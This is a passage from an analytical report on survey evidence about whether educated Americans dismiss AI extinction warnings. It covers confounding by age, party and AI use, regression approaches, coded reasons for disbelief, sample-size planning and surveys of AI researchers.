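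A single measure of outlook can't represent graduates, because their expectations of AI vary by topic. In an earlier survey, Elon University in North Carolina asked American adults whether AI's effects by 2040 would be more positive or more negative in various parts of life. On politics and elections, 59 percent of college graduates expected mostly negative effects, compared with 40 percent of people with a high-school education or less. Graduates were also more pessimistic about privacy, and by 10 points about wealth inequality and civility. But 46 percent of graduates expected mostly positive effects on people's day-to-day work, compared with 21 percent of those with no more than high school.

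A graduate in Elon's survey could thus be optimistic about AI in offices and pessimistic about AI in elections. Elon left people with some college out of the comparison, so its gaps are probably larger than the gaps between everyone with a degree and everyone without one. The survey also predates the incidents and warnings of 2026, and it did not ask about anything close to human extinction.

People with more education seem more likely to support rules about how companies build AI, as they were in AIPI's poll, but this doesn't hold for every kind of intervention. In the Rasmussen Reports poll, 83 percent of both college graduates and people with graduate degrees supported a law requiring companies to design AI to protect constitutional rights, compared with 72 percent of people who stopped at high school. But 64 percent of both high-school and college graduates supported taxing technology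 companies to guarantee every American a basic income if AI eliminates millions of jobs.

### Income and race as stand-ins for education

When a pollster doesn't publish results by education, readers may use income instead. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 46 percent of people with household incomes of at least $100,000 thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, compared with 57 percent of those between $50,000 and $100,000 and 56 percent of those below $50,000. The gap between the top group and the other two combined is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real. On the prediction that people will no longer be able to control AI, the figures were 58, 64 and 65 percent in the same order, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone who treats income as a stand-in for education could cite the answers about destroying humanity as support for the popular claim that educated people are more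 dismissive of the warnings.

Quinnipiac's March poll, which reports answers by both income and education, shows that income can be a misleading stand-in for education. Among graduates, 86 percent were concerned about AI, 9 points more than other adults. But by household income, concern was lowest in the richest group, at 76 percent above $200,000, compared with 79 percent below $50,000, 84 percent from $50,000 to $100,000 and 83 percent from $100,000 to $200,000. A reader who had only the income figures might have concluded that educated people worry less. On excitement, the income and education gaps ran in the same direction, with 52 percent of the richest group excited. Income can therefore match the education gap or reverse it, and the education figures are needed to tell which.

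Household income is an imperfect guide to education, partly because it depends on how many people in the home work. A retired teacher with a master's degree may live on $40,000 a year, while two electricians who live together may earn $180,000. Some respondents also don't disclose their income, which is probably why about a tenth of YouGov's sample doesn't appear in any income column.

Another common substitute is "white with a degree", which American political pollsters use because white voters with and without degrees often vote differently. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, has separate rows for "White College" and "White Non-College" in its results on optimism about AI's future development, but only one row each for Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents. Among white respondents with degrees, 46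 percent were optimistic and 44 percent pessimistic, compared with 41 percent and 43 percent among those without.

White graduates were thus slightly more likely than white people without degrees to be optimistic, and also slightly more likely to be pessimistic, because fewer of them gave neither answer. But this comparison leaves out people who were not white, who made up 27 percent of graduates and 30 percent of people without degrees in the AI Policy Institute's weighted sample. Blue Rose found that Black respondents were more optimistic than either white group, with 47 percent optimistic and 33 percent pessimistic, and Asian respondents were similar. Those rows don't show whether Black and Asian graduates differ from Black and Asian people without degrees. The gap in the whole population could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap among white Americans, or run in the opposite direction.

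## Separating education from age, party and AI use

Graduates differ from other adults in race and in many other ways. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, they were older than other voters, more likely to be men and slightly more likely to be Democrats. Twenty-six percent of voters aged 18 to 34 had a four-year degree, compared with 40 percent of those aged 50 and over. If one of these characteristics also influences views on AI, it can create a gap between graduates and other voters when education has no effect, or hide the effect of education when there is one.

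Age differences alone can produce a gap in concern between graduates and other people. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Suppose a country had only these two age groups, and graduates gave the same answers as other people their age. If a quarter of graduates but half of everyone else were young, 37.5 percent of graduates would be concerned (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 30), compared with 45 percent of the others (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30). The 7.5-point gap would come entirely from age.

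The size of such a gap is the difference in how common the characteristic is between education groups (here 25 percentage points) multiplied by its effect on the answer (here 30 points). A characteristic that is about equally common among graduates and other people can't produce much of a gap, however strongly it affects opinion.

### Age and party

Graduates aren't much older than other voters. Suppose concern fell in even steps from 60 percent in the youngest of the AI Policy Institute's four age groups to 30 percent in the oldest. With the poll's actual age mix, age alone would make graduates about 2 points less concerned than other voters. The direction is consistent with the popular claim, but the gap is far too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

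Younger adults are more concerned than older adults about human extinction from any cause, not only from AI. When YouGov asked about it, 62 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 and over, almost the same gap as for AI. Concern about nuclear weapons and world war didn't vary with age. Asking the same people about nuclear war is a good check on general pessimism, but it wouldn't remove the influence of age, so a pollster would have to adjust for age separately.

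Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that older people were less likely to think AI could cause extinction, yet the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause in AI research. Because graduates are older on average, their age could make them look slightly dismissive when asked about extinction and slightly alarmed when asked about a pause.

Party is unlikely to explain much of the education gap, because the two education groups have similar politics. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 38 percent of graduates and 34 percent of other voters were Democrats, while 32 and 36 percent were Republicans. Because these shares differ by only 4 points, even a 50-point disagreement between Democrats and Republicans would produce an education gap of just 2 points. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reports a June poll of 4,531 adults in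 which 61 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their household, yet the worry was spread fairly evenly across education levels.

### AI use

Use of AI differs much more by education. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), conducted in early September among 1,519 American adults, found that 74 percent of people with a four-year degree had used AI tools in the past month, compared with 53 percent of those with no more than a high-school education. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of people who used AI somewhat or very often were concerned about it ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70 and 69 percent, so frequent users were not simply more worried about everything.

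Putting the two polls together gives a rough idea of what use alone would do to an education gap.

- Graduates: 0.74 × 63 + 0.26 × 37 = 56 percent concerned.
- People with no more than high school: 0.53 × 63 + 0.47 × 37 = 51 percent concerned.

Based on AI use alone, graduates would be about 5 points more concerned than non-graduates, the reverse of the popular claim. So if a poll on extinction found no education gap, graduates could still be about 5 points less concerned than non-graduates who use AI as much as they do.

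This is only an illustration, because the polls were more than two years apart and one counted anyone who had used AI in the past month, while the other asked how often people used it. Someone who tried a chatbot once in August 2025 would count here as a frequent user. Verasight also asked about frequency, which allows a closer match. It found that 58 percent of graduates used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 42 percent of people with no more than a high school education. Thirteen percent of graduates and 28 percent of the high school group never used it. Occasional users made up 29 percent of each group, so their opinions hardly affect the comparison. On these figures, graduates would be 4 to 5 points more concerned.

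The weaker assumption is that AI use still goes with concern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026). Of those who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. Combined with Verasight's usage shares, those figures imply that graduates are about 4 points less negative than people with no more than high school. Annenberg asked about the country's prospects, not extinction, so AI users may be both less negative about the country and more concerned about extinction. But a pollster who wants to adjust for AI use has to measure it in the same survey as belief in extinction, because the direction of the adjustment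 isn't obvious beforehand.

It is also unclear whether AI use shapes people's opinions of AI or their opinions shape their use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) predicted how often people use generative AI from their skills, education, occupation and concern about its effects on mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs. Concern helped predict use, more so for women than for men. Some people presumably avoid AI because it worries them. Verasight asked 498 people why they weren't using AI, and 44 percent said they didn't trust it, while 28 percent were concerned about its impact on society. Graduates gave the second reason more often (33 percent) than people with no more than a high school education (21 percent). If worry keeps some people from using AI, adjusting for use removes part of the variation in opinion that the pollster is trying to compare.

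Younger adults are also more likely to use AI. In Verasight's survey, 72 percent of adults under 30 had used AI in the past month, compared with 48 percent of those 65 and over. Age probably explains some of the difference YouGov found between users and never-users, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For age alone to explain why 63 percent of frequent users were concerned, nearly all of them would have to be under 30.

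### The 12-point gap over a ban

The largest education gap that fits the popular claim is in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where graduates were 12 points less likely than non-graduates to prefer a temporary ban to guardrails. The institute also split these answers by age, party, gender and race, so it is possible to work out how large an education gap each would create alone.

Twenty-six percent of Democrats chose the ban, compared with 18 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of independents and others. Weighting these figures by each education group's party mix gives expected support of 21.3 percent among graduates and 21.0 percent among other voters. Party alone would therefore make graduates 0.3 points more likely to choose the ban, but they were 12 points less likely.

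The table repeats the calculation for the other characteristics. A minus sign means that graduates would choose the ban less often.

| Characteristic | Share choosing the ban over guardrails | Gap it would produce alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 24% at 18–34, 20% at 35–49, 19% at 50–64, 21% at 65 and over | −0.4 |
| Party | 26% of Democrats, 18% of Republicans, 19% of others | +0.3 |
| Gender | 21% of men, 21% of women | 0 |
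| Race | 22% of white, 23% of Black, 17% of Hispanic, 13% of Asian and other voters | +0.1 |
| Actual gap by education | 13% with a degree, 25% without | −12 |

The age estimate is approximate because it uses the number of people interviewed in each age group, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if every graduate belonged to the age group that liked the ban least and everyone else to the group that liked it most, the gap would be only 5 points.

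AI use is harder to rule out because the institute's tables don't split this question by use, but Verasight's figures set a rough limit on its effect. They imply that about 74 percent of graduates and 56 percent of people without degrees use AI, a difference of 18 points, and that 38 percent of all adults don't use it. Only 21 percent of voters chose the ban. Even if all of them were non-users, which is very unlikely, 55 percent of non-users would have chosen it, and the difference in use would produce a gap by education of 18 percent of 55, or 10 points, which is less than the 12-point gap. If non-users were 15 points more likely than users to want a ban, which is more plausible, use would account for less than 3 points.

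So most of this gap comes either from schooling or from something the tables leave out, such as income or occupation.

### What a regression adds

Adjusting for one characteristic at a time can't deal with overlaps like the one between age and AI use, because adding the two adjustments together counts the same young users twice. A regression handles them all at once. In its simplest form, the researcher fits an equation to everyone's answers:

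concern = a + b × degree + c × age + d × AI use + error

Here "degree" is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else. The number b is the estimated difference in concern between a graduate and a non-graduate of the same age who use AI equally often. If b is close to zero but the raw education gap is large, the other characteristics account for the gap.

The equation can adjust only for what the pollster measured, and it can't be estimated from published tables because it requires individual answers. The meaning of b also depends on which characteristics are included. Adjusting for age is safe because education doesn't affect age. But a degree often leads to an office job, and an office job to using AI every day. If that use makes graduates more concerned, the added concern is part of the effect of education, and adjusting for AI use will leave it out of b.

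Two of the surveys with such a regression measured support for policies. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, adjusting for age, gender, income, race, political orientation and exposure to AI. Education had no effect on support for slowing AI down or for banning the most advanced systems. Participants rated the bans without being offered an alternative policy, which makes the result more consistent with the AI Policy Institute's polling than it first appears. When the institute asked voters to choose between its ban and no regulation, graduates and other voters supported the ban equally.

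Demographic characteristics together explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in support for these policies. Adding trust in governments, companies and AI raised the figure to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent. One of the four statements used to measure perceived risk was "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The average response to it was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, a little below the midpoint.

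Bullock and colleagues used that statement to predict support for policies and didn't report whether education predicts agreement with it. Testing the popular claim requires a regression of agreement on education, which anyone could run because the survey's data are public. With about 390 graduates and 710 others, a difference of roughly a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale would be unlikely to arise by chance, before allowing for any weighting. The answers date from 2023, but no later poll seems to offer a more direct test.

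Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. After adjusting for age, income, occupation, country, ideology, knowledge of AI and how risky people thought it was, those with more education agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation. But when participants chose between hypothetical sets of rules, the elite group favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. The researchers defined this group by high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, so the result can't show which of the three matters. Together, the findings suggest that educated people could want more regulation of AI while being less cautious about its development.

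*What's scaring people about AI?*, an article by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports a small study whose outcome was closer to the warnings. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, including superintelligence, whose description mentioned "the end of all life on earth". Of 12 characteristics in a regression, including education, only being a woman and being spiritual predicted higher average concern by more than a negligible amount. The model explained just 8 percent of the variation.

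Averaging 16 concerns could hide a difference on one of them. Travis M. also looked at each concern separately and listed only the correlations that were statistically significant and stronger than 0.15. For superintelligence, the only listed correlation was with spirituality. But if a little over a third of participants had degrees, a correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a gap of about 15 points on a yes-or-no question. An education gap of 12 points could therefore have gone unlisted, so the study makes a huge gap unlikely but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

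Rethink Priorities came closest to testing belief in extinction. Its researchers modelled people's answers using age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then used the model to estimate answers for the whole population. Age was the only demographic trend they described for the question about how likely AI was to cause extinction. When asked how much they worry about AI's negative effects in daily life, people with no more than a high school education were slightly more likely to answer "not at all". There could still be an education gap on extinction too small for the researchers to mention, particularly as models of this kind pull the estimates for different groups towards each other when there is little data.

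### Knowledge of AI

Graduates might also know more about AI, which could make the warnings seem either more or less credible to them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the best evidence because it tested people's knowledge instead of relying on their own estimates. It asked them what AI could already do, and the pollsters grouped them by the number of correct answers out of 16. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15 percent got seven or fewer. In the high-scoring group, 53 percent had college degrees, and in the low-scoring group, 22 percent did.

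Among the high scorers, 79 percent said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65 percent of the moderate group and 48 percent of the low group. If about 37 percent of adults have degrees, knowledge alone would make graduates about 4 points more likely than other people to say so.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, the test included questions on whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and most people got them wrong. Somebody who thinks the warnings are hype would probably say AI can't do either and lose marks, so a high score may partly result from taking the warnings seriously. Second, some of the gap on extinction may come from people who had no firm opinion on anything in the survey, because low scorers were also less positive about AI's benefits. Only 68 percent of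 them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91 percent of high scorers.

Knowing about AI is different from using it or being confident in one's knowledge of it. Bryson Gillette found that people with high and moderate knowledge scores had similar AI use to adults overall. Among daily users, 39 percent were open to unrestricted development of AI, the same share as among people with low scores. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, the figure was 46 percent. A pollster who asks people how much they know about AI could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tests them. Other research is also mixed. Travis M. found that self-rated knowledge didn't predict concern, while *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies, found that computer literacy sometimes makes people see algorithms as fairer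 and sometimes makes them more aware of privacy risks.

Education probably produces some of this knowledge. In two representative German surveys described in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, the share of people who said they had some or good knowledge of AI rose with each level of education, and their self-ratings agreed moderately well with a test. The surveys can't show that teaching caused the difference, because curious people may both go to college and read about AI. But if college does teach people things that change their view of the warnings, it would be a mistake to treat knowledge as a rival explanation, because it is one of the ways education affects that view.

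The practical solution is to fit the regression both without and with a control for knowledge. The first version estimates the whole difference between graduates and other people of the same age, and the second estimates how much of that difference remains among people with equal knowledge. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for knowledge, which was associated with stronger support for regulation. Their estimate for education would probably have been larger without that control.

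## Finding out why people disbelieve

A regression can show whether graduates disbelieve extinction warnings more often than similar people without degrees, but not why either group disbelieves them. To find out why, researchers have to ask people for their reasons, and few have done so.

### What 342 people wrote

A 2023 Rethink Priorities survey came closest to finding out why people disbelieve the warnings. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, asked whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, and had them explain their answer in a brief comment. Lance Bush sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and David Moss went over them again. A comment could count towards several themes, but only for what it explicitly said. For example, a comment that AI is nothing to worry about did not count as a denial that AI would cause extinction.

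The numbers of people in the table are worked out from the published percentages.

| Theme | Share of the 342 | People | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | 123 | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 80 | AI won't wipe us out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 74 | Today's AI is too weak to be a threat |
| Control | 8.8% | 30 | People program AI, so it will do as they say |
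| Benefits | 8.8% | 30 | We should embrace AI for the good it can do |
| Not capable | 5.0% | 17 | A computer has no consciousness or emotions |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | Films have put the idea in people's heads |
| Not physical | 0.6% | 2 | AI has no body with which to harm anyone |

About ten people mentioned science fiction. One of them wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies." Allowing for chance, the share of similar people who would mention it is probably between 1.6 and 5.3 percent.

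Rethink Priorities didn't publish the themes by education, but only ten of the 342 people mentioned science fiction, so the split hardly matters. Even if just a quarter of the 342 had degrees and all ten were among them, they would be only 12 percent of the graduates.

None of the themes covers marketing hype. Comments from just two people that AI has no body got their own theme, so even a couple of comments about companies profiting from the warnings would probably have got one. If nobody in a sample of 342 gives a reason, the share of people who would give it is unlikely to be above 1 percent. But the survey is from 2023, before Bender and Hanna's book and the magazine articles of September 2026, and the hype argument may be much better known now.

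These figures could understate both reasons. One person whose comment Rethink Priorities filed under "control" also dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis", which is close to the science-fiction reading. Another called the risk "overblown" and thought governments using AI on their own people were the greater danger, which is roughly what critics of hype argue. More importantly, many people only asserted that AI would not cause extinction, and some of them may have had the Terminator in mind without saying so. Moss also warned that people may not know why they hold a view and may make up a reason when a researcher asks.

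The sample also skewed young. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight the responses to match the population. Among the younger half, 43 percent mentioned other priorities, compared with 28 percent of the older half. Older people were somewhat more likely to say that AI would not cause extinction (28 percent against 19), but that difference was only just significant by the conventional test, and the researchers checked many possible differences. They found few other differences, but the sample was so small that they could have missed even fairly large ones.

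Some of the 342 may have objected only to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. A study of disbelief should first ask people how likely extinction is, then ask those who say it is unlikely to explain why in their own words. "Other priorities" would probably then be a much rarer answer, because it is a poor explanation of why something won't happen.

Moss was struck by how many people thought that if AI can't cause extinction today, there is no need to worry now. One person complained that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. This reason depends on the state of the technology, so it is the one most likely to have changed since 2023.

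### Open-ended studies since 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a larger sample. Researchers have since asked Americans open-ended questions about AI several times, but mostly about why they worry. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two-thirds of respondents didn't trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and insufficient control and regulation. Someone could give any of these reasons and still dismiss warnings of extinction.

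In these studies, the people who bring up films often take the danger seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script. In the first script, the reason to worry about catastrophe was that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They started to mention *2001*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

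The script had mentioned Hollywood, which probably prompted some of these references. A coder who counted every mention of *Terminator* as a dismissal would have misclassified people who were frightened. Coders need to record separately whether someone mentions a film and whether they use it as a reason for disbelief. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew Research Center, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that a notable share of Pew's open-ended answers also mentioned films. Pew had asked about the risks of AI, so those answers can't simply be counted as dismissals either.

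Engagious's groups suggest that the "not yet" objection may be easier to overcome than Rethink Priorities could have known. But Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the result. It split its groups by sex and ideology, not education.

The view that extinction warnings are marketing hype comes up less clearly. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April. One question quoted Musk calling AI an existential risk more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage it. A majority didn't, and several pointed out, without prompting, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. The hype argument usually starts from that contradiction, but it can also lead people to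 conclude that Musk is right about the danger and reckless to add to it. The same survey found that opinions of Grok, his chatbot, had more to do with Musk than with the product. Answers to a question about extinction that names him would probably also reflect opinions of Musk.

YouGov used an AI interviewer in April 2026 to ask 1,184 people what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Of these, 32 percent talked about corporate responsibility and trust, and 20 percent about long-term existential risk. The first figure is partly due to the question, which was about companies. The second includes people who fear AI weapons or a shift in power as well as those who fear extinction. Participants also had to agree to be interviewed by an AI, which must have kept away some of the people most hostile to AI.

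### How large a better study would have to be

Suppose 3 percent of disbelievers without degrees mention science fiction, as in Rethink Priorities' sample, and 6 percent of disbelievers with degrees do. The number of disbelievers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two shares written as fractions. The 1.96 sets the usual standard for ruling out chance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent probability of detecting the gap if it exists. For shares of 0.03 and 0.06, the bracket is 0.0855 and the squared gap is 0.0009, so n is 7.84 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 745.

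31 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents disagreed with the CAIS sentence. At that rate, finding 745 disbelievers in each group would take about 2,400 people per group, or 4,800 in all. The likelihood question recommended earlier would reduce that number, because far more people call extinction unlikely than reject the CAIS sentence. The last column of the table assumes that two-thirds call it unlikely.

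| Share mentioning a reason in the two groups | Disbelievers needed per group | Respondents per group if 31% disbelieve | Respondents per group if two-thirds disbelieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 6% | 745 | 2,400 | 1,120 |
| 3% and 9% | 242 | 780 | 360 |
| 3% and 12% | 130 | 420 | 200 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 630 | 290 |

Weighting would increase all these required sample sizes, by 85 percent if the design effect were as large as in AIPI's poll. With its 342 people split evenly into two groups, Rethink Priorities could reliably have detected only a gap about as large as that between 3 percent and 10 or 11 percent.

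The study would be affordable. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for message experiments. At that rate, a little over $8 a person, recruiting 4,800 respondents would cost about $40,000, plus the wages of whoever reads their comments.

Even a well-established gap between 3 and 6 percent would do very little to support the popular claim, because 94 percent of the graduates who disbelieve would have given some other reason. People who say that the educated dismiss the warnings as Terminator fiction presumably mean that many of them do, perhaps a third. A hundred graduates who disbelieve would be enough to tell a third from 3 percent, since the margin of error on 33 percent would be about 9 points. AIPI's June poll included 320 graduates, so an ordinary national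 poll with one extra open-ended question would find about a hundred who disbelieve, even at the lower rate of disbelief. It would need the larger sample only if the share who gave that reason turned out to be small, which would already count against the claim.

### Open answers and lists

Open-ended questions favour whatever comes to mind first. People with two reasons may write down only one, and people in a hurry write "it won't happen". Graduates may write longer comments, which have room for more reasons, so they could mention science fiction more often without finding that objection any more persuasive. Researchers can check for this by counting only the first reason each person gives, or by comparing comments of similar length.

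People also have to read the comments and sort them into themes. A team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers an open-ended question and found that coding the answers by hand captured their range better than the automated methods it tried, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Two people should code each comment separately, without knowing the respondent's education, and publish how often they agreed. With only ten comments in a theme, a few disagreements could change the result.

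Lists have the opposite fault of drawing too much agreement, because agreeing with a reason takes less effort than thinking of one. In May 2026 CBS News asked 2,064 adults about four possible motives of AI companies, and between 68 and 78 percent said yes to each. The average respondent accepted about three of the four. If a pollster offered "the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful" as a reason for disbelief, many people would accept that too. That reason also sounds shrewd, which may appeal to some respondents more than others.

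A list also needs words that everyone understands, which rules out "criti-hype". Otherwise, education will affect the answers through vocabulary. Yam told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that when Pew drafts questions she thinks of a retired aunt who would ask what "data" and "patterns" mean.

It is best to ask both kinds of question, with the open-ended one first and no way for people to go back and change their answers. They would then see a list of reasons in random order and pick the one closest to their own. The list should include the common themes from 2023, such as control and "not yet", as well as films and marketing, and leave room for another reason. If 1 percent of graduates wrote about marketing unprompted but 30 percent picked it from the list, most of the 30 percent would be people who like the argument when they see it, which is useful to know but doesn't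 explain why they disbelieved the warnings.

### What people think companies want

People who dismiss extinction warnings as marketing hype believe that AI companies act in their own interest and that this interest explains the warnings. Pollsters have asked a lot about the first belief but almost nothing about the second.

CBS News asked whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. It published answers by education only for white respondents, about 800 without a four-year degree and 500 with one. The last column uses a design effect of 1.64, calculated from the spread of the poll's weights.

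| Companies encourage AI's use to… | All adults | White, no degree | White, degree | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 79% | 82% | +3 | 1.0 |
| Replace human workers | 78% | 77% | 80% | +3 | 1.0 |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% | 72% | 76% | +4 | 1.3 |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 64% | 75% | +11 | 3.3 |

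White graduates were not more cynical than other white respondents by a statistically significant margin. The only clear difference was that graduates were more likely to believe that companies want to make life easier. But the question was about why companies promote AI, not why their executives warn about it. Someone who thinks Altman wants power might see that as a reason to be more afraid.

Liberals and conservatives differed more. Eighty-six percent of liberals said that companies wanted more power, compared with 75 percent of conservatives. Yet in Engagious's focus groups, liberals found warnings from the heads of those companies fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The comparison is rough, since the participants were different and the focus groups were small, but if suspicion of the companies were the reason people rejected the warnings, liberals would have been less convinced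 than conservatives.

Other polls show widespread distrust but not what people conclude from it. Gallup (2026) reported that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI. In February 2026 YouGov found that majorities didn't trust AI much and thought companies were investing too much in it. Someone who thinks the investment is a bubble may well dismiss the extinction warnings as hype, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone would also say that companies are investing too much.

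Pew has come closest to asking about hype. In results that Yam discussed with 80,000 Hours, 21 percent of the public thought the media made AI a bigger deal than it is, 36 percent thought they made it a smaller deal than they should, and 36 percent thought they got it about right. The 21 percent includes people who thought either the benefits or the dangers were exaggerated, so it is a rough upper limit on the share of the public who see extinction warnings as marketing hype. But the question was about journalists, and the share among graduates could be much higher.

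A pollster could test the marketing-hype reading more directly by varying who gives the warning. Half the sample would read a warning from the head of an AI company that AI could kill everyone, and the other half would read the same warning from a professor with no stake in any company. Both halves would then answer the same question about how likely that is. If graduates discount the executive's warning much more than the professor's, and other people don't, that would support the marketing-hype reading. If they discount both equally, they must have some other objection. Respondents wouldn't have to explain their answers, so the test would avoid Moss's worry about invented reasons.

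### Whether handing people a reason moves them

Even if few people think of these arguments themselves, they might be persuaded on hearing them. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov tested this by randomly assigning each of its 1,000 respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support for a pause was 57 percent among respondents given no arguments, 61 percent among those told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because of "profound risks", and 60 percent among those also told that critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

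The critics' objection lowered support for the pause by one point, but with only about 330 people for each version, the poll couldn't reliably detect even a 10-point drop. The third version also called the risks overstated without giving a reason, and it didn't mention films or money, which give the two popular arguments their force. The experiment makes it unlikely that mild criticism destroys support for precautions, but it provides little evidence about belief, and YouGov's article on it gives no results by education.

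Extinction warnings do badly at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In a method called maximum difference scaling, each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked which message in each set would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition, and which would make them least likely. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest overall.

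According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the body it is worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers weighted the sample by education but don't discuss results by education in the text, so the abstract's phrase doesn't show whether graduates disliked the theme more than anyone else.

This method also ranks the themes only against one another, so existential risk could finish last even if everyone found all six frightening. A low score means that the message motivates people less than the others do, and there may be several reasons for that besides disbelief. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests three: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to connect with a takeover by machines. It cites research that found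 that even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth. None of the three reasons has much to do with films or marketing, but the paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

A British trial had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by the founder of a technology company, reports that Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100 and job losses 58. This index doesn't measure belief either, since people can accept that an asteroid could wipe out humanity without ever signing a petition about it.

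Where researchers have measured changes in belief, persuasion has favoured the warnings, and its effect has depended on how much people had already heard. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about AI risk raised their estimate of it, and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The evidence about the experts is too weak to rely on, but the newcomers' response suggests that a critique of the warnings would also have most effect on people new to the subject. Graduates have probably read more about AI, so they may be harder to persuade in either direction, and newcomers who hear the Terminator argument first may be more easily persuaded by it.

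Testing whether a critique's effect differs by education takes many more people than testing whether it works at all. An experiment with about 500 participants would probably detect a critique that lowered the share of people who call extinction likely from 25 to 15 percent. To detect an effect 10 points larger among graduates than among other people, researchers would need about 2,000 participants, half of them graduates, because they would be comparing two effects, each estimated from half the sample.

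## Surveying academics, AI researchers and students

National polls include too few academics to show their views, so testing this part of the popular claim requires separate surveys. People who cite such surveys often treat AI researchers, academics in other fields and university students as a single educated public. Nearly all the evidence is about AI researchers, who are an odd group to represent academics in general because they know the technology from the inside and some of them work for companies that sell it.

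### The one thing that worries AI researchers most

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team published a report on the survey in 2025 and a paper, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues' *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in 2026. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online repository since 2020, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. Nobody was paid to reply. The final sample was 4,260 people in 92 countries. Of these, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations and 71 percent had a PhD.

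The team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, while a rival group of researchers reports 4 percent. Both figures are correct, because the team counts everyone who started the survey and the rival group counts only those whose answers the team analysed.

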